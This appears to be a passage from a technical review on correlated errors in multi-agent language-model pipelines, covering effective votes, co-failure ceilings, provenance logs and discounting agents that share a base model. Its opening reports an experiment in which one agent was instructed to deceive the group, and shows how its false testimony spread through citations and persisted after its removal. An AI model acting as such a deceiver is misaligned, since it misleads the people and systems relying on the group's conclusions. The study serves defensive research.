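The agents voted privately before any exchange, after reading everyone's testimony, and after each of three rounds of discussion. They could also vote "unknown." The results below cover GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.5, with 360 runs per version. They exclude the deceiver's vote, and a majority means at least three of the other four agents.

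| Final outcome | All honest | One deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the deceiver's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |
| Majority for another location | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Grok did best when everyone was honest and worst when one agent was a deceiver. About 85 percent of the final gap in correct majorities appeared as soon as the agents read the testimony. Discussion then strengthened whichever account was ahead. It raised correct majorities by 10.8 percentage points in honest groups and majorities for the deceiver's location by 15.8 points in deceived groups.

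The three agents that had not seen the last move mentioned the honest witness about as often as the deceiver, but the share of their statements that endorsed the deceiver's location rose to 70.7 percent, compared with 25.4 percent for the honest witness's. Among agents that relied on only one of the two accounts in the last round, the false account had passed through an average of 2.7 citations and the true one through 1.3. By then, many agents were citing other agents that had cited the deceiver.

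Using only GPT-5.5, Yan and colleagues removed the deceiver before the discussion to test whether it had to keep arguing to mislead the others. The other four agents reached a correct majority in 93 of the 120 stories when the deceiver left without giving any evidence, but in only 37 when it left behind one false testimony, close to the result when it stayed. In the last round, honest agents still cited the false testimony in 273 statements and endorsed it in 197 of them. An operator who removes a compromised agent therefore also has to withdraw its claims and everything that other agents derived from them.

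The drop from 72.5 to 14.2 percent makes the agents' reasoning look worse than it was. Under their instructions, at most one participant might be unreliable. Once the lie was introduced, the evidence was consistent with either Hannah or Lucas being unreliable. "Unknown" was then the best-supported answer, so some of the groups without a majority for any location were right not to choose one. The 43.3 percent that settled on the deceiver's location are a clearer failure.

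In a follow-up test, three observers with no evidence of their own joined the discussion. Majorities for the false location fell by 90 percent, but correct majorities fell too. Yan and colleagues conclude that observers make groups cautious without correcting them. But when the evidence cannot settle the question, making a group cautious does correct it.

### Independent answers and provenance

One way to limit repetition is to have each agent answer before reading the others' reports, and to keep those first answers. If D first answers "yes" and changes to "no" after reading B and C, the receiving agent can see that D's "no" is not a separate reading of the contract. This need not reduce accuracy much, since in tests by Choi and colleagues, voting on first answers did at least as well on average as debate.

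But first answers are useful only if each agent has enough evidence to give one. In Yan's experiment, before the agents exchanged testimony, more than three quarters of the votes were "unknown," and no group had a correct majority. Agents with different pieces of evidence have to share them. They could then vote without discussion, but that would have avoided only the last 9 points of the 58-point gap in the experiment, because most of the gap came from the testimony itself.

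Another remedy is to track provenance, a record of where a report came from, the evidence behind it and who relayed it. Yan and colleagues recommend that designers separate first-hand evidence from relayed claims and check where each claim came from. Their own experiment shows that labels alone are not enough. Agents gave testimony on cards that already distinguished moves they had seen from messages they had received, and a summary of an agent's earlier cards did not count as new evidence. The groups still failed, partly because a liar can label an invented event as something it saw.

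The software that runs the pipeline can keep a more trustworthy record by logging which documents and messages each agent received. If B's report never reached C, directly or through another agent, then C did not repeat it. If C received B's report but never opened the contract, a program should count the two as one report. If C received both, it might have relied on B's report, but the log doesn't show how much. Keeping the first answers helps in that case by showing what C thought before it received B's report.

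Such a log is easiest to keep when one operator runs every agent. Forsling and colleagues describe networks of vehicles, pedestrians and ground stations in which it quickly becomes impossible to track which sensor supplied which information. The same problem arises when agents belong to different companies or read web pages copied from one another. The operator then has to look for copied mistakes or use a rule that stays valid however correlated the reports are.

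### When repetition carries information

Discarding every repeated report would go too far. Dong and colleagues point out that a copier may verify some of what it copies, so its agreement can be real evidence. How much evidence depends on whether the agent would have refused to repeat a false claim. If C has read B's claim and repeats it, the odds that the claim is true should change by the factor

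$$\frac{P(\text{C repeats the claim}\mid\text{the claim is true})}{P(\text{C repeats the claim}\mid\text{the claim is false})}.$$

An agent that repeats every claim it hears gives a factor of 1, so its report adds nothing. An agent that passes on 90 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones gives a factor of 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). If C reads the contract itself and is right 70 percent of the time regardless of what B said, the factor is 2.33 (0.7 / 0.3), the same as for an independent report.

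An operator can measure this factor by giving C true and false claims and recording which ones it passes on. The test should use the same instructions as C's real work, since the models that Kawada and Kellis tested adopted solutions they had rejected when acting as judges. In the contract case, C's "no" deserves extra weight if the log shows that C opened the current agreement and its amendments, and if C has previously refused to repeat false claims about such clauses.

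## Errors that models share

A pipeline's log can show that agent C never received agent B's report, but not whether C would make the same mistake on its own. The first step in measuring that risk is to count how often two agents are wrong on the same questions.

Suppose two agents are wrong on shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of the questions. If their errors are conditionally independent, both are wrong on a share $e_1e_2$. If both are wrong more often than that, their errors are correlated, and the correlation coefficient $\phi$ measures the excess. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the identity

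$$P(\text{both wrong})=e_1e_2+\phi\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

B and C are each wrong 30 percent of the time. They are both wrong on 9 percent of questions if $\phi$ is 0, on 19.5 percent if it is 0.5, and on 30 percent if it is 1. One value of $\phi$ is enough if each agent is wrong equally often whether the true answer is "yes" or "no." If an agent leans towards "yes," the operator should calculate $\phi$ separately for contracts that contain the clause and contracts that don't.

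### Four measures of shared error

Accurate agents often agree even when their errors are independent, because they are usually both right. Two independent agents that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on 82 percent of yes-or-no questions. Two agents that are each right 70 percent of the time, with an error correlation ($\phi$) of 0.5, agree on only 79 percent. Raw agreement would make the independent pair look more dependent, so researchers also use measures based only on errors.

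| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Questions on which two agents give the same answer | Rises with accuracy |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Of the questions both get wrong, the share with the same wrong answer | Always 100% on yes-or-no questions |
| Correlation of errors ($\phi$) | How far joint errors exceed the independent rate | Covers only pairs |
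| Co-failure rate | Questions on which every agent in the pool is wrong | Needs many labelled questions, because such failures are rare |

Two agents can fail together without giving the same answer. If B, C and D report notice periods of 30, 60 and 90 days and the contract says 45, all three are wrong, but the receiving agent can tell from their disagreement that something is wrong. If all three report 60 days, it has no such sign. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how often two models fail together separately from how often they give the same wrong answer when they do.

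### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, though it covers an earlier generation of models. It used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 12.7 percent by chance.

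Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. An operator who judged independence by company name would have counted the two models as separate sources.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors. The researchers' regression for Helm predicts 60 percent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 percent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate.

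These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Models can agree more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are much more plausible than others. Strong models also err mostly on hard questions and on questions with a faulty answer key, and when the key is faulty, they may agree on an answer marked wrong because it is actually correct. A higher rate of agreement on errors also doesn't mean more shared errors in total, since accurate models make fewer errors.

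Shared errors also mislead an agent that checks others against its own answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the grading model counted as correct. The grades also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks wherever they were right and the grading model was wrong. A receiving agent that answers the contract question itself and then scores A, B, C and D against that answer will have the same bias.

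### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent agents that would carry the same information as a correlated group. The usual formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. For $k$ agents with an average pairwise correlation of $\phi$, it is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

If $k$ errors have equal variance and every pair has positive correlation $\phi$, the variance of their average is $1+(k-1)\phi$ times what it would be if the errors were independent. The effective number of independent reports is $k$ divided by this factor. It approaches $1/\phi$ as $k$ grows and never exceeds it.

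| Average correlation | 3 agents | 9 agents | 30 agents | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | under 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | under 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | under 2.6 |

The last row uses the correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The nine models carried 2.18 effective votes, and the first five alone would have carried 1.96. Three other tests gave similar results:

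| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Weighting the models differently barely helped. On the first test, weighting each model by its measured accuracy raised the result from 72.0 to 72.2 percent, and Dawid and Skene's label-free method lowered it to 70.7 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their average correlation to 0.456.

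Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. In the first test, all nine models were right on 290 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those 51, so 29 of the 319 unanimous answers, or 9.1 percent, were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02 percent would have been wrong.

Adding models does not seem to raise the limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three kinds of language task and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes.

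In the contract example, the effective number gives a rough way to discount B, C and D. Each has a weight of 0.85, and A has a weight of 1.73, so "no" wins only if B, C and D count as more than 2.05 effective votes, which requires a correlation below about 0.23. At Kohli's average correlation of 0.391, the three agents count as 1.68 votes with a total weight of 1.43, and the probability of "yes" is about 58 percent.

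To use this rule, an operator has to measure the correlation on labelled questions of the same kind. Kohli found that the estimated number of votes settled after about 200 questions. Even if the operator knows the exact correlation, the verdict remains uncertain, because the formula describes the variance of an average rather than the probability that three particular agents are all wrong.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

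Suppose that every model fails on the same 5 percent of questions, and that each errs independently on 20 percent of the rest. Each model is then wrong on 24 percent of questions, and the correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.17. Three models all fail on 5.8 percent of questions. With ten models, the rate is about 5 percent, and adding more models cannot bring it below 5 percent.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) derives a ceiling on accuracy from the co-failure rate $\beta$, the share of questions that every model in a system gets wrong. If the system always outputs one of its models' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed $1-\beta$, because on those questions there is no right answer to select. The ceiling applies to majority votes, weighted votes, routers (which choose one model for each question), and debates that end with one of the original answers.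 It does not apply to a receiving agent that reads a source document, such as a contract, and works out its own answer.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2 percent. The best single model solved 83.6 percent of the problems. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have solved 94.8 percent.

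The correlations between pairs of models underestimated how often all 67 failed together. Chen fitted a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, to the joint errors of every pair, and it predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3 percent of problems. A simpler version with one average correlation predicted 2.1 percent. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted rate, with a 90 percent interval of 1.7 to 3.4 times. The interval is wide because it depends on only 17 problems. The gap grew with the number of models, from no gap for two models to the full 2.5 times for 67.

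No better formula could close this gap in general, since Chen proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine the co-failure rate. B, C and D can illustrate this. Suppose each is wrong 30 percent of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, so that any two are both wrong on 13.2 percent of questions. The following pools both fit those figures:

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
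|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Exactly two wrong | 24.6% | 9.6% |
| Exactly one wrong | 25.8% | 40.8% |
| All three right | 44.6% | 39.6% |
| Factor by which three noes raise the odds on "no" | 8.9 | 4.0 |

A's "yes" multiplies the odds on "yes" by 5.67, so the receiving agent should accept "no" from the first pool and "yes" from the second. The effective number of votes is 2.14 in both cases, so an agent that relied on it would favour "no" both times.

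An operator can instead estimate the co-failure rate by running every agent on the same graded questions and counting those that all of them miss. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to compute a confidence interval for a proportion, then gives a lower limit on the true rate. Chen calls the result a certificate because it limits what any selection rule could gain before anyone builds one. In the mathematics test, the models all missed the same 17 of 330 problems, which gives an interval of 3.0 to 8.1 percent. No selection rule is therefore likely to exceed 97.0 percent accuracy on such problems, which is 13.4 points above the best model. If the best agent were already right 95 percent of the time, the same limit would leave at most 2 points to gain, which might not justify the cost of running the others.

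Even if at least one model in a pool gets each question right, combining the models' answers may not improve accuracy. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was right every time, while the best single model was right on 84.6 percent. Some of that gap may come from lucky guesses, because when many models guess among four options, at least one will usually pick the right one. When Chen asked 79 of these questions without the options, every model failed on the same 10.

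Selecting the right answer is also hard. Chen tried four routers on an easier set of questions with 15 models. The best router captured about 9 percent of the possible gain, which was indistinguishable from no gain. When GPT-5 mini had to choose a model for each question, it chose the one with the best overall record every time.

### Legal questions and rough estimates

A majority vote can miss the right answer even when some of the models give it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

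The researchers attribute the vote's failure to correlated errors, but unequal accuracy also contributed, because the vote gave a model that was right 58 percent of the time the same weight as the best one. Voting was still almost ten percentage points more accurate than picking a model at random, which would be right 74.6 percent of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues also found that models clustered by ability rather than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they measured closeness by raw agreement, which rises with accuracy, so the clusters are weak evidence of which models share mistakes.

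Sampling one model repeatedly helps even less than mixing models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Averaging the answers of 30 agents on the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent. If the answers to each question had been unbiased as well as independent, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

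The agents did not influence one another, and their answers to any given question varied independently around the model's average answer. That average was usually wrong, and more samples could not correct it. Across questions, the errors of two agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 agents equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. For agents on different models, the correlation was 0.591, which makes 30 equivalent to 1.65. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93 percent but did not reduce the error they shared.

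These models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and ran without extended reasoning. The result may not hold for frontier models, but it shows that 30 agents can give nearly the same wrong number for reasons other than a low temperature or a shared conversation. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but changed the team's error by at most about 1 percent.

### Independently written programs

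Software engineers faced the same problem before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a voter accepts the majority's output. The method should be highly reliable if the programs fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two universities (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). The programs decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

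In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed, and the others each succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened in about 126. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. The programs that failed together came from different universities in some cases and the same university in others.

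Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. The specification did not cause either error.

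Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Something similar could explain why more accurate language models agree more on their errors, if training first removes the mistakes particular to each model and leaves their mistakes on questions that are hard for all of them.

Knight and Leveson limit their result to this one application, so the experiment does not show that voting is useless. They conclude that engineers should not calculate reliability as if failures were independent, and should wait for further evidence before using N-version programming where failure could endanger lives. Their conclusions were controversial, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accuse some supporters of N-version programming of misstating what the experiment did. The question matters again because language models have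 made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

### Why models make the same mistakes

A shared base model is the clearest cause of shared errors. In the Fermi study, errors were much more strongly correlated between agents on the same model than between agents on different ones. Chen found a similar gap on a general-knowledge exam, with a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

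Sharing only a developer matters less. In Kohli's first test, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Kim and colleagues found somewhat larger effects on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared company added 6.6 points to agreement on errors and a shared architecture added 7.6. Models that shared neither still agreed far more often than chance.

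Agents that have nothing else in common can still have correlated errors, because some questions are harder than others. Kohli tried to isolate this effect by grouping the sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the real panel and one with independent errors, or 13.5 percent with ten levels. These figures are probably underestimates, because sentence pairs that divide people aren't necessarily hard for models. The answers also showed a bias toward reporting contradictions, which accounted for about half of the mistakes on questions that all nine models missed.

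Errors in the answer key can make models appear to share a mistake when they are right. In the Colombian test, one of the ten hardest questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)." Others referred to a document that the models did not have or a ruling too recent to be in their training data. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 percent of their answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' common error by only about 5 percent. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 even on simple curated statements with almost no labelling errors. Faulty keys therefore cannot explain most of the correlation, but they could distort a co-failure rate based on 17 problems. An operator should manually check every question that all agents miss.

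The way a test is set up can also make errors correlated. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali found none when the answers were independent, but did find them when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Agents that share a prompt template may likewise share errors unrelated to their training.

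None of these studies isolates the effect of shared training data. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Spiro lists overlapping web text, similar training from human feedback, and similar architectures as possible causes, but could not separate their effects. The correlation is also hard to interpret because Spiro subtracts the outcome from each forecast, so an unpredictable event produces a similar error for every forecaster, however different their training.

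The cause of a shared error matters mainly when the operator chooses a remedy. Supplying a missing amendment can correct all three agents at once, and replacing a duplicate base model can make their errors less correlated. If the clause is hard for every model, the operator needs a lawyer to read it.

### When a mixed pool helps

Choosing agents with less correlated errors can improve a pool if the agents are about equally accurate. On the general-knowledge exam, Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three samples from the best single model. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average and was ahead in all 60 ways that Chen divided the samples. On competition mathematics, where the different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage fell to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

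Mixing models of unequal accuracy usually made results worse. Chen also formed all 455 groups of three from the original 15 models, and on the same exam a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. In the Fermi study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams that each used only one of those models, but none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team running on the most accurate model.

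Accuracy matters so much because it also affects how often agents are wrong together. Two agents that are each wrong 20 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, are both wrong on 7.2 percent of questions. If each is wrong only 10 percent of the time, both are wrong on 5.5 percent, even with a correlation of 0.5. Gorbett and colleagues read true-or-false judgments from the internal activations of 15 models and found that diversity alone helped little. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent.

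An operator can select a panel for both accuracy and diversity. The 32-judge study by Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models. Replacing at most two members raised a measure of diversity by 25 to 56 percent and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models removed were among the six most accurate, but they largely duplicated others on the panel. Their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

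In the contract pool, replacing C and D with other agents that are also 70 percent reliable could change the verdict. If the replacements lowered the average correlation among the three weaker agents from 0.39 to 0.20, three noes would count as 2.14 votes instead of 1.68, and by the rough rule they would outweigh A again.

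## Discounting agents that tend to agree

If B, C and D run on the same base model, the receiving agent can count them as one source by giving each a third of a vote. Their combined weight is then 0.85, the weight of a single agent that is right 70 percent of the time, so A's "yes" wins with a weight of 1.73. In general, each member of a dependence group of $k$ agents gets $1/k$ of a vote, so the group counts as about one vote regardless of its size.

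Giving a group one vote is exactly right only if its members are copies. If their errors are partly correlated, the group should get more. For example, three agents carry 1.68 effective votes at the average correlation Kohli measured. But the operator can apply the one-vote rule without labels or an estimate of the correlation, knowing only which agents belong together.

### Finding the group

Berti-Equille compares three signals of dependence. The simplest is a shared base model, which the operator can identify from provenance records before any agent answers. This signal doesn't help if every agent uses a different one. For the 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested on Colombian law, giving each model one vote is the same as taking an ordinary majority vote, which was less accurate than the best model. The evidence for grouping agents by developer instead is weak, since Kohli found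 that errors were only slightly more correlated within companies than between them.

Discounting by raw agreement requires no provenance data. The operator counts how often each pair of agents gives the same answer, right or wrong. An agent that agrees with each of $m$ others on more than a chosen share of questions gets a weight of $1/(1+m)$. Accurate agents also agree often, so the rule may discount them even if they are independent. The loss of accuracy can be small, though. In a simulation with 13 independent agents, discounting by raw agreement gave 98.3 percent accuracy, compared with 99.2 percent for Dawid and Skene's method and 97.8 percent for majority vote.

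In principle, shared errors are the strongest evidence that agents are copying, as in copy detection. But without labels, the method has to judge errors against its current best answer. If B, C and D are copies that always outvote A, their answer becomes the best answer, so they never appear to share a mistake and the method doesn't discount them. This circularity arises when the copies are the majority, which is when a discount matters most.

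Berti-Equille took the answers of 13 real agents on ARC, a set of school science questions, and added artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each question. The accuracy of majority vote collapsed once the artificial agents were the majority. When the records showed that the artificial agents shared a base model, allowing one vote per base model kept accuracy at about 86 percent, however many were added. When the records listed a different base model for each artificial agent, discounting by raw agreement still gave about 72 percent accuracy, while discounting by shared errors gave about 46 percent.

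### A vote with exponents

Berti-Equille built the discount into a truth-discovery method called BP-TD, which stands for belief propagation for truth discovery. Like the one-coin model of Dawid and Skene, it alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the agents' reliabilities. The difference is that each agent's contribution has its weight $w_a$ as an exponent. With $K$ options, the belief that $v$ is the right answer to question $q$ is

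$$b_q(v)\;\propto\prod_{a\text{ answered }v}r_a^{\,w_a}\times\prod_{a\text{ answered otherwise}}\left(\frac{1-r_a}{K-1}\right)^{w_a},$$

where $r_a$ is the current estimate of agent $a$'s reliability. (BP-TD also averages over the uncertainty in $r_a$, which the formula leaves out.) If every weight is 1, this is Dawid and Skene's formula.

The exponent undoes the double counting. In the contract example, each "no" multiplies the odds by 2.33, so three of them multiply the odds by 12.70. With a weight of one third, each multiplies the odds by the cube root of 2.33, so the three together multiply them by 2.33, the same as one report at full weight.

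After computing the beliefs, BP-TD updates the reliabilities much as Dawid and Skene's method does, then repeats both steps. On the first pass it knows nothing about the agents, so all of them have the same reliability $r$. If $W_v$ is the total weight of the agents that answered $v$, the formula reduces to

$$\ln\frac{b_q(v)}{b_q(u)}=(W_v-W_u)\,\ln\frac{(K-1)\,r}{1-r}.$$

If agents do better than chance, the logarithm on the right is positive, so the answer with the largest total weight wins. The first pass is therefore an ordinary weighted vote, and the estimated reliabilities affect the answers only from the second pass on.

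### Thirteen agents on five base models

Berti-Equille tested a badly unbalanced pool of 13 agents. On MMLU, the six agents running Llama 3.2 were right 43 to 49 percent of the time, and the four running Qwen 2.5 were right 76 to 83 percent. Mistral, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 each had one agent, with accuracies between 61 and 63 percent. The least accurate model therefore had 6 of the 13 votes in a majority vote.

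The four benchmarks were MMLU, ARC, SciQ (easy science questions) and TruthfulQA, which offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers. Each had 100 to 160 questions.

| Method | MMLU | ARC | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 84.7% | 96.9% | 65.0% |
| Dawid–Skene | 50.0% | 84.0% | 96.9% | 55.1% |
| BP-TD without the discount | 51.3% | 84.9% | 96.9% | 56.6% |
| BP-TD, one vote per base model | 71.6% | 87.9% | 97.6% | 58.6% |
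| Best agent, chosen with labels | 82.3% | 90.5% | 97.6% | 80.1% |

Only the MMLU gain over majority vote was statistically significant. Dawid–Skene failed on MMLU because it gave the most weight to the largest group, the Llama agents. Its answers matched that group's most common answer on 98.8 percent of questions, and that answer was right only 47 percent of the time. Its reliability estimates nearly reversed the true order of the agents, with a rank correlation of −0.62, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite one. BP-TD, which discounts by raw agreement, had a correlation of +0.94.

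Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from the weights. With one vote per base model, the first pass was right 71.7 percent of the time, and repeating the updates barely changed this. Without this discount, repeating them lowered accuracy from 62.4 to 51.3 percent, because each round gave the Llama agents more credit. An operator who only wants answers can therefore use the simple weighted vote. The later passes help identify which agents are reliable.

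Fractional votes also worked better than giving each group a single vote for its majority's answer. When Berti-Equille tested the single-vote method on MMLU with the same groups, accuracy was 67.2 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for fractional votes. If four agents in a group of six choose one answer and two choose another, fractional votes preserve that split.

The benefit shrank but persisted in a larger test of 10,000 MMLU questions, where giving each base model one vote produced the right answer 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for majority vote. All of these agents ran on open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may duplicate one another less. Every question was multiple choice, whereas prose reports have no fixed options to count. The base models had also probably seen the benchmarks in training, which could change how many errors they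 share.

The discount did not help on TruthfulQA, apparently because it shifted influence from the best agents to less accurate ones. Giving each base model one vote cuts the Llama agents' share of the vote from 46 to 20 percent and the Qwen agents' share from 31 to 20 percent, while the three remaining agents' share rises from 23 to 60 percent. Those three were much more accurate than the Llama agents on MMLU, but on TruthfulQA they were right only 44 to 56 percent of the time, no better than the Llama agents at 52 to 58 percent.

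### When the largest group is the best one

To test how much the result depended on the pool, Berti-Equille repeated the comparison on 2,852 smaller pools, 713 for each benchmark. For each benchmark, 378 pools were random selections of 5 to 11 agents, and the other 335 were chosen so that the four Qwen agents were the largest group. The table compares one vote per base model with majority vote.

| Largest group | MMLU | ARC |
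|---|---|---|
| Not the most accurate (random pools) | Better in 98% of pools | Better in 87% of pools |
| The most accurate (random pools) | Worse in 84% of pools | Worse in 77% of pools |
| The most accurate (constructed pools) | Worse in 87% of pools | Worse in 94% of pools |

On MMLU, the median gain in the first row was 10 percentage points, and the median losses in the other two rows were 3 and 5 points. On SciQ, the discount made almost no difference. On TruthfulQA, it lowered accuracy in most pools of each kind, so knowing whether the largest group is the best one isn't always enough to tell whether the discount will help.

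Adding slightly altered copies of the strongest agent to the full pool had a similar effect. Ten copies raised the accuracy of majority vote on MMLU from 61.2 to 80.8 percent, because the copies were usually right. The accuracy of BP-TD with one vote per base model stayed at 71 to 72 percent.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found the same tension among 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from the Qwen2.5 family. Bugaud first combined the models within each family, then gave each family one vote, weighted by its accuracy. On 2.5 percent of the questions in the VQAv2 benchmark, the best model was right but the ordinary weighted vote was wrong. Voting by family raised accuracy on those questions from 0 to 26 percent. However, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on a set of easy questions that made up 47.7 percent of the total, and this cancelled the gain.

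A version that gave more weight to accurate families gained 0.49 points on VQAv2 but lost 0.60 points on TextVQA, where models have to read text in images and the large Qwen2.5 family was the strongest. A milder discount improved all three benchmarks, by 0.17 to 0.31 points. It divided each model's weight by its family's size to the power 0.4, so that five related models counted as about 2.6 votes. It also favoured families with at least one strong member, and identifying those families requires labelled data to measure accuracy.

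An operator without labels would need some other sign of whether the largest group is strong or weak. Berti-Equille tested two statistics on the 2,852 pools: how often the largest group's answer matched the answer of the remaining agents, and how often BP-TD overturned the majority. Given one pool in which the discount helped and one in which it hurt, the first statistic ranked the two correctly 53 percent of the time across all four benchmarks and the second 51 percent, where chance would give 50 percent. The average level of agreement doesn't help either, because it was nearly the same on MMLU, where the discount helped the full pool, and on TruthfulQA, where it did not.

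### Where the argument for discounting fails

The case for one vote per group has four steps:

- Agents on one base model tend to make the same errors.
- Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent agents.
- Counting the group as one vote removes the excess weight.
- With the excess gone, the winning answer is right more often.

There is good evidence that agents built on the same base model share errors, so by Bayes' rule their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent agents. Counting the group as one vote removes the excess weight, but it removes too much if the members are only partly correlated. It also doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, because it gives more influence to the other agents, which may be less accurate.

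Suppose five copies of one agent always give the same answer to yes-or-no questions and are right 80 percent of the time, while three independent agents are each right 60 percent of the time. The copies win every majority vote, so the majority is also right 80 percent of the time. Counting the copies as one vote, with ties broken at random, lowers accuracy to 72 percent. If the copies are instead right 60 percent of the time and the independent agents 80 percent, the same change raises accuracy from 60 to 85 percent.

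In both pools, four of the copies' five votes are redundant and should be removed. The mistake in the pool with strong copies is to give the remaining vote the same weight as everyone else's. The log-odds formula gives it a weight of 1.39 and the other three agents 0.41 each, or 1.22 together. With these weights, the receiving agent would follow the copies and keep its 80 percent accuracy. So the missing premise is that the agents outside the group are at least as reliable as the group, which can't be inferred from the group's size.

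An operator could try to fill this gap without labels by treating each group as one agent and estimating its reliability from how often the groups agree. That would work if the groups' errors were independent. But Kohli's nine models had substantially correlated errors even though they came from seven families, so the estimates could go wrong in the same way as before.

### Surprisingly popular answers

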